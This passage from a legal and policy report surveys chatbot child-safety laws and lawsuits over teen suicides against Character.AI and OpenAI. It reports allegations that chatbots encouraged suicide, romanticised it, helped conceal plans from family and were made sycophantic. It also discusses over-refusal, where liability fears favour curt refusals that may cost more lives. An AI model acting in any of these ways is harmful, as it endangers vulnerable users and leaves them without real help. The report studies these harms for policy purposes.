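The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law appears to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law removes SB 243's special duties to known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. Between those dates, neither law will require a provider to remind a 13-year-old to take a break. A provider would still be unwise to turn its reminders off.

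### Other state and federal measures

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that providers must tell users of every age that they are talking to AI, at the start of a session and every three hours. They must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to crisis services. Providers don't have to file reports, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation. A violation lasting a year would cost up to about $5.5 million, however many users it affected. That could ruin a small app but would barely affect a company the size of Google. California's penalties per child are a stronger deterrent for large providers.

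*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had companion chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that passed such laws in 2026 alone, so the total depends on which laws one includes.

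Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* explains that these laws regulate the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company trained the model. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are the broadest, covering any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation. Some states require hourly reminders for minors. Washington and Oregon let individuals sue. Oregon also sets damages by statute, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the bigger step.

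Other states prohibit particular conduct. The ABA Journal reports that Texas bans the use of AI to encourage self-harm or violence, and that New Hampshire treats a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm as a violation of its child endangerment laws.

Congress has several competing bills. The best known is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age verification for all chatbot users, and fine companies up to $100,000 if their chatbots encourage minors to kill themselves. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader framework, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit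 romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports. Another July bill would bar features designed to make minors emotionally dependent, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026).

In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described federal action as uncertain, and new proposals that summer suggest that Congress had not agreed on an approach. A provider should track the GUARD Act's progress closely, because its ban would block any plan to offer teenagers a safer companion.

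In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry by ordering Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters, test for harm to children and enforce age limits. The FTC used a power to collect information for studies, so it wasn't accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the orders created no new safety duties. But the answers could help it bring cases under existing law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. If a company advertises parental alerts that rarely arrive, for example, the FTC could bring a case without a chatbot statute.

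### Rules in other countries

Australia relies on industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner can enforce. Codes that apply to AI companions took effect in March 2026. They require services to keep minors away from sexual material and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and to use age assurance where the risk is high. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the commissioner sent legal notices to the providers of Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protect children.

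The UK's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but not others. In November 2024, the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act applies if users can share chatbots or their output with each other, if the chatbot searches several websites, or if it can generate pornography. A private conversation with a chatbot that meets none of these conditions could fall outside the Act. In February 2026, the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. The extension would cover a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not necessarily one that praised a 14-year-old for skipping meals, because content can harm children without being illegal.

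The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Providers must also make clear that a chatbot is AI unless this is obvious. These rules contain no suicide protocol, so providers have to work out how they apply to a distressed 15-year-old. Data protection law has produced more direct enforcement. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks.

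In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly talked about suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have to recognise likely minors, switch them to a special mode and allow appeals. Human takeover is the most ambitious of all these duties and would require thousands of staff on a service the size of ChatGPT.

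| Law | Who is covered | Age checks | Self-harm duties | Reporting | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, probably including some general assistants | None, but extra duties to known minors | Published protocol with crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 | Private suits for actual losses or $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law (from 2027) | The same chatbots, with most duties only for those open to minors | Determine age or protect everyone as a child | Parental alert or direct crisis line when danger is imminent | Audit summary to the attorney general | Up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional, and private suits |
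| New York | AI companions | None | Detection and crisis referrals | None | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Australia | Online services, including AI companions | Where the risk to minors is high | Keep harmful material from minors | When the regulator demands it | Up to A$49.5 million |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Chatbots with sharing, search or pornography, with an extension announced | Highly effective checks for the most harmful material | Remove illegal encouragement and protect children | When the regulator demands it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
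| EU, AI Act | AI systems offered in the EU | No general rule | No specific protocol, but a ban on harmful exploitation | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| China, December 2025 draft | Human-like services with emotional interaction | Recognise likely minors | Human takeover and contact with a guardian | Safety assessments for larger services | Can include suspension of the service |

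Few of these rules deal with pathogens or poisons. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the risk that a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. But it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so poisoning a family with a chatbot's help would fall outside the definition.

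### Actual knowledge or a duty to find out

SB 243's extra protections depend on whether the provider knows that a user is a minor. Axios reports the objection that such knowledge is hard to prove and that companies can therefore claim ignorance more easily. A critic in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* calls similar provisions elsewhere a "technical loophole", because they can miss users who are probably minors but haven't said so.

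The rule also discourages companies from learning users' ages. A provider that builds a good age prediction model takes on duties that a competitor without one avoids. It isn't clear what counts as knowledge, either. When Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, the chatbot acknowledged it, but a company could argue that no employee knew.

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that providers can't verify a user's age without invading privacy. That is a fair objection to demanding a passport from everyone, but a weaker one to California's age signal, which gives the provider only an age bracket. Web users will lose more privacy, since they may have to submit a selfie or document. A better rule might treat a provider as knowing whatever its users have already told it and its own systems have inferred, and require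 further checks only when that evidence conflicts. Such a rule would still miss children who gave no sign of their age.

### Fixed rules or a general duty of care

A fixed rule makes clear what a company must build and a court must check. For example, anyone can see whether a reminder appears after three hours. But the reminder may do little for a child who reads it, and a company can comply while its chatbot gives that child terrible advice between reminders. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly because AI companies change their products every few months.

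A general duty of care covers harms that the legislature didn't foresee. *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, objects that such a duty is vague and untested in court, so companies may restrict minors or even all users to avoid liability. This worry is reasonable, because a company can expect to be sued over a single disastrous answer but not over many needless refusals.

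Adam's Law combines the two approaches. The time limits and default settings are fixed, while the duties to assess risks and take reasonable measures leave room for judgement. This seems better than either approach alone because the fixed rules give small companies a minimum to work from and the general duties stop large ones from treating that minimum as enough. The law's main weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to measure results, so a provider could document every policy without learning how often its chatbot fails to respond safely to a suicidal teenager.

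### Bans for minors or safer products

In 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for instance by encouraging self-harm (Rogers, 2026).

No current chatbot could meet AB 1064's standard if a court took it literally, so the bill would have amounted to a ban. Testing can't rule out rare failures, and a company that knows its chatbot might fail once in 100,000 replies can foresee the harm.

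ITIF objects to banning minors even from companion chatbots, where the case for excluding them is strongest. It argues that bans deprive young people of the chatbots' benefits, and that teenagers get around the bans by using their parents' details or VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Adam's Law requires safer products rather than banning minors from using them, but its costs may have a similar effect to a ban. A company that admits minors must carry out risk assessments, build parental controls and, if it is large enough, pay for audits. It can avoid nearly all of this by excluding them. OpenAI may decide that teenagers are worth the expense, but a small company whose good homework tutor meets the definition of a companion may not. Regulators could reduce these costs by providing standard risk assessments and free test conversations.

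### Objections in court and in practice

American courts have blocked several laws meant to protect children online. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free speech rights too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning gives less support to age checks on chatbots, since most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read.

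The ruling most relevant to Adam's Law may be *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), about California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. A federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to give opinions on speech and censor it for the state. WilmerHale reports that California has now replaced the act with a similar but stricter law, AB 226.

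Adam's Law also requires risk assessments, so a company could use the same argument against it. California could answer that these assessments cover how a company's own product behaves rather than articles or videos made by other people. This answer is stronger if a chatbot's replies aren't protected speech. The judge in the Character.AI case declined to rule that they were, but that was an early decision by one trial court. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend, because it states a plain fact. The ban on romantic talk with children restricts particular content, so it is more open to challenge.

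The web standard for age checks faces a separate risk because it comes from California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. In 2025, the same appeals court left most of that law in force but declined to judge its age-assurance rules, which had not yet taken effect. If a court later strikes down those rules, chatbot providers could lose the standard that Adam's Law requires them to follow.

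The first practical objection is the number of laws. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that conflicting requirements would complicate compliance without protecting children. Large providers can design their products to meet the strictest rule in each area, but a company with ten employees may have to leave some states.

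Some of the differences between state laws come from industry lobbying. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. A company that does this can't fairly blame legislators alone when rules differ from state to state.

Civil liberties groups object for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes the federal CHATBOT Act proposal because it argues the bill would impose a single model of parenting on every family (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The same concern applies to parental controls that assume it is safe to tell every parent about their child's chatbot use.

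Official enforcement of the new American laws has barely begun, partly because most of them take effect in 2027. In the meantime, states have used older laws. Kentucky's attorney general, for example, sued under privacy and consumer protection laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports.

The federal government may also try to block state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation and created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws. The order asks officials to propose a federal law that would override many state rules, but not child safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so a provider that ignored Adam's Law in the hope that the federal government would override it would still face penalties for every affected child.

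## Answering for harm in court

New chatbot statutes let some injured users sue, but families have so far relied mainly on older law that judges developed for faulty cars, badly labelled medicines and careless professionals. Courts must decide whether a chatbot can be a defective product, and when a company is liable for a death caused by the user's own actions.

### What a family must prove

Most of the suits combine the four claims in the next table. The details vary by state, and the descriptions follow California law because most of the death cases against OpenAI are there.

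| Claim | What the family must show | Why suicide makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user care, was careless and so caused harm | Courts rarely make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide |
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, and an unsafe design caused the harm | The danger may lie in the chatbot's words rather than its design |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | A warning might not have changed what anybody did |
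| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused the death | The person might have died anyway |

California's supreme court made it harder to sue for negligence over a suicide in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old man who killed himself had sued the church whose pastors counselled him. The court ruled that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to one. A provider could argue that its chatbot owes users no more than the pastors did. That argument fits a case where the chatbot only failed to get help, but it is much weaker if the chatbot helped plan the death.

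Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, so they haven't held others responsible for earlier carelessness. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court decision, allows an exception if the carelessness produced an impulse the person couldn't control. A teenager who plans his death for weeks doesn't fit that exception well. A better argument for families is that suicide is exactly the danger a crisis safeguard exists to prevent, so it can hardly excuse a company whose safeguard failed.

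A design claim avoids some of these problems because the family doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps families because the company holds most of the evidence about other designs it could have used.

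All four claims require proof of causation. According to the *First Amended Complaint* in the Raine case, Sam Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week died by suicide after probably discussing it with ChatGPT. ChatGPT has so many users that some of these deaths would occur even if every reply were perfect. A death after such a conversation therefore does not by itself prove that the chatbot caused it.

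Statistics may not settle the matter either. Suppose that 1,000 users in some group would have died anyway and that bad replies raise the number to 1,200. If R is the ratio of the second number to the first, then

share of deaths due to the replies = (R − 1) / R = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

The replies have caused 200 deaths, but each family can show only a 17% chance that its own loss was one of them. A civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On statistics alone, that would require the replies to have more than doubled the risk of death. Transcripts can provide evidence about the person who died rather than the average user. They may show, for example, that a boy hesitated and the chatbot talked him out of telling his mother.

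### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her lawyers describe it as the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company.

According to the suit, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, when Apple's App Store rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up. He spent much of his time with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and their conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and began doing badly in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

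He told the character that he was thinking of suicide. In some messages it told him not to hurt himself, but the suit alleges that when he doubted whether his plan would work, it replied that this was no reason not to go through with it. On his last evening he wrote that he would come home to the character. It asked him to do so as soon as possible, and he died moments later.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they could support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead but dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

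She ruled that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls this a distinction between design and content. The missing age checks and the lack of a way to exclude indecent material count as design. The distinction is harder to apply to the character's last message. Its wording is content, but someone designed the app to keep characters in role even when a child talks about dying.

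Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech but did not hold that the output was protected speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left open whether they could explain it later, so the order did not rule out First Amendment protection for chatbots. The order also did not settle whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, covers chatbots, because the company hadn't relied on it.

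The claims against Google and the founders also survived. Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups that represented Garcia, stresses that she adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew about the dangers. The founders had to remain in the case because they were personally involved in the product. If other courts adopt that reasoning, founders may have to defend such suits alongside their companies.

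In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. They didn't disclose the terms. Garcia avoided a trial and years of appeals, but no jury decided whether Character.AI had caused her son's death, and no appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

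On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 lawsuits from four California counties into one proceeding in San Francisco, JCCP 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, but Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which is suing over a killing, opposed it. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

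Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for the coordination in a motion covering eight of the cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Because only two of the five were minors, even perfect age checks would not have prevented most of these alleged harms.

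The proceeding has grown quickly. In July it had about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs and a committee of six to help them (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). None appears to have reached a jury, and Swift expected the litigation to take years.

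National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordination as a sign that harm from AI has become large-scale product litigation. That is true of the procedure, which saves families money because one set of lawyers can question OpenAI's engineers on behalf of everyone. But even if Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a product and a jury finds it defective, each family will still have to establish causation by showing what it did to one person.

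One of the newer cases may be harder for OpenAI to defend than the Raines'. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes him as a boy who liked art and photography and made peace among his friends. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a kind of philosophy mentor and presented ancient suicides as noble. It also alleges that ChatGPT agreed to schedule social media posts for after his death.

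In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed this suit and two others over harm to users' mental health. OpenAI could argue that when Adam Raine died, it hadn't yet understood how its safeguards failed in long conversations. By the time Mathias died a year later, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the problem, faced several suits over it and announced fixes. If the allegations are true, the company will find it very hard to argue that his death was unforeseeable.

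Coordination also doesn't extend to the federal courts. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit that overlaps with one of the state cases, because he doubted the state case would resolve it. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversations.

### The Raines' case and OpenAI's defences

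The Raines bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. In the fifth, they accuse OpenAI of unfair business practices, partly because helping someone to commit suicide is a crime in California and practising psychology there requires a licence. The sixth is for wrongful death and would compensate the parents for their own loss. The last is a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

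The Raines' main design argument is that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. They also allege that OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. The Raines note that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their account, but a boy whose crisis was getting worse might have written more under any rules.

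The old refusal may also be a poor example of a safer design, since it ended conversations that a suicidal person may need. The Raines would have a stronger argument if they proposed a narrower alternative, in which ChatGPT kept talking about Adam's feelings but refused any help with methods or concealment. Their comparison with copyrighted text supports this alternative too, because it suggests that OpenAI could block one kind of output.

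*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports OpenAI's first defence, that Adam's misuse of the platform caused his actions. The terms of use required a parent's permission for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. These rules may matter if he deliberately disguised his purpose. But manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and OpenAI had written instructions for exactly such conversations. Californian law also lets minors cancel most contracts they make, so a 16-year-old's acceptance of the terms gives OpenAI little protection.

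Misuse could still reduce the award. California divides responsibility by percentage, even in product cases. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the user, the company would pay $7 million. The jury would compare the boy's conduct with what could be expected of someone his age, and might well assign no fault to a boy in a suicidal crisis.

A company that injures an unusually vulnerable person can't avoid liability by arguing that a sturdier person would have been unharmed, but it can argue that the person would have died at about the same time without its product. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, his medication and his attempts to get help from others is relevant to the second argument. The Raines can reply with the transcripts, in which ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to leave a sign that might have led his family to stop him.

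OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would remove the strict liability claims if a court agreed. The best precedent for the company may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. A federal appeal court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. But it also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended.

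A loss on this point wouldn't end the families' cases. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge rejected product liability claims in California's coordinated social media litigation but let the negligence claims continue. If a court ruled the same way in their case, the Raines would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and OpenAI would no longer have to justify its design under *Barker*.

OpenAI can also raise free speech as a defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Osbourne had recorded a song for the general public and knew nothing about the young man. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the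 case, that it intended to help criminals.

A chatbot fits neither case neatly. Unlike a singer, it answers one person whose plans are in its context, but unlike the publisher, OpenAI did not want to help anyone die. Speech protection should probably depend on what the plaintiff wants the company to change. An order to check ages or send flagged chats to a reviewer would not restrict ideas, whereas an order never to discuss Stoic views of suicide would, and adults would lose something as a result.

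Section 230 is the weakest of the defences, although OpenAI invoked it in its response to the Raines. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. Users write the dangerous messages posted on a forum, but OpenAI's model composes ChatGPT's answers, even if it learned from other people's writing.

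OpenAI could reply that a chatbot which only repeats or summarises a web page resembles a search engine. That argument may protect some answers, but probably not a personal reply to a boy's photograph. Even if it does, Section 230 may not block claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeal court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed, after their sons died in a crash, because the claim didn't depend on anything the boys had published.

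### Suits by the states

Attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about causation. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix say the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so nine courts may now consider many of the same claims.

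The suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. A state that proves deception doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits call several measures a façade, including the app's age ratings of 12 and 13 and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT sycophantic and humanlike to keep people using it.

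OpenAI's promises will matter more in these suits than ChatGPT's performance. A claim that a product is "safe" may be too vague to mislead anyone, but a statement that parents will receive an alert in an emergency can be checked. The alerts' failure in Common Sense Media's test could therefore carry more weight here than in a death case, where the family must connect the failure to one child's death. OpenAI can point to its August 2025 public warning about long conversations. The warning helps it against later claims but draws attention to what it told parents before then.

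The second accusation is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Montana bases this claim on its privacy law. The day before the states sued, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data in federal court in California. Plaintiffs in such a case don't have to show that anyone died or was in crisis. If millions of children qualify, even a small sum for each could cost OpenAI more than a large award to one family.

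The states' suits also cover other matters, including poor tax advice, and Iowa has added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. California's own suit is further from child safety, since it concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows what a state can ask for, including abatement, which means making a company remove a continuing danger to the public. Few families could obtain that by themselves.

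Google faces a suit, filed in November 2026, over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old. Garcia had to connect Google to another company's product, but Google provides Gemini itself, including the versions for minors. If the 13-year-old's account listed the correct age, Google can't argue that the child wasn't allowed to use Gemini or that it mistook the child for an adult. The case would then depend on whether the protections for that age were good enough.

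### When the provider goes bankrupt

A successful claim is worth little if the company can't pay. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company and turns the people suing it into creditors. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and injured users share what remains with other creditors, such as suppliers and landlords. If $20 million from the sale of the company's assets is left for creditors who are owed $200 million, each receives ten cents on the dollar, so a family with a $5 million claim gets $500,000. The buyer usually takes the assets free of the old debts, so the same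 chatbot characters can keep talking to users while the families can collect only from the bankrupt company.

This is why the claims against Google and the founders in *Garcia* mattered. Google could pay regardless of what happened to Character.AI. Families who settled in January may have received their money long before October, but any still waiting for payments from Character.AI would have joined the other creditors.

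A buyer may also want users' conversations. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company has since announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that user data will go to the buyer but the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

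That exclusion protects only the children whom Character.AI has identified. If a 15-year-old claimed to be 20 and the age model failed to detect it, her private chats would be sold with the adults'. Adults also have reason to object, because many wrote to a character about illness, sex or despair without expecting a stranger to buy the record. American bankruptcy courts can appoint an ombudsman to examine a sale that would break the seller's privacy policy, but many policies expressly allow the company to transfer data to a new owner.

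Deleting everything would create another problem, because a parent who learns next year that her son had been confiding in a character would need his chats to find out what happened, and perhaps to sue. The court could order a neutral custodian to keep minors' records for a fixed period, release them only to the user or the family under the court's supervision, and then destroy them. Money for this would have to be set aside before the creditors were paid.

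### What money, orders and insurance can do

In a California wrongful death case, relatives can recover funeral costs, lost financial support and damages for the loss of a child's company, but not for their grief. The survival action can add compensation for what the dead person suffered, and punitive damages if the company consciously disregarded people's safety. The Raines also want back what Adam paid for his subscription since January 2025, about $80 at $20 a month.

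Large awards can change what companies build. Fifty suits that each cost OpenAI $10 million would total $500 million, enough to pay for many reviewers. But an award comes years after the design decision, and by then the company has usually replaced the model. Settlements are faster and spare parents a trial in which lawyers would question them about their marriage and their son's illness, but they often require the parties to stay silent about the case. Engineers at other companies did not learn from the Garcia settlement which safeguard had failed.

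Court orders can prevent harm directly, but only if they are well designed. The Raines ask for age verification, parental consent, warnings about dependence and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when self-harm or suicide methods come up, and OpenAI to notify parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation could leave a teenager alone at the worst moment. The notification rule, unlike Adam's Law, has no exception for a parent who is the source of the danger. A judge can't easily test such rules before imposing them, so an order should let the monitor report on their effects and propose changes.

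Insurance helps most when the provider is small. A policy can pay a family even if the company has failed, and an insurer may demand age checks or test results before it agrees to cover an app. But cover is becoming harder to get. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. California forbids insurance against punitive damages so that companies bear the punishment themselves. States could require companion apps to carry a minimum amount of insurance, much as they do with drivers, which would keep out companies that no insurer would cover.

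### Harm that no court will hear about

Providers are legally liable for only some of the harm for which they may be morally responsible. A girl who recovered after a chatbot turned her against her friends may have no injury that a court would recognise. The 200 families in the earlier example may each fail to prove that the company caused their relative's death, although it caused all 200. Other parents never find the conversations, or live abroad and can't afford an American lawyer.

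The law also treats the two kinds of mistake unequally. In the report's earlier comparison, 100 users died when the chatbot kept talking with care, and 130 died when it refused. Each of the 100 might leave months of transcripts in which a lawyer could find a badly judged sentence. The transcripts of the 130 would show a short refusal and a helpline number, so hardly any of their families would have a case. A company that thought only about lawsuits would choose the policy with 30 more deaths. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating a careful attempt to help as evidence of reasonable care, even when the attempt failed.

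A company that wins in court may still owe a family an explanation. If Section 230 protected OpenAI, or if a jury thought Adam would have died anyway, his parents would still have good reason to ask why 377 flagged messages led to no action. On Kiener's view of responsibility, the company owes them an answer whether or not anyone was at fault. Lawyers usually advise companies to say as little as possible while a case is open, so the families who most want an explanation may wait longest for it. Hospitals have faced the same difficulty, and many American states now stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as evidence of liability. A similar rule for chatbot providers, extended to factual accounts of what went wrong, would let a company tell parents what it knows within weeks of a death.
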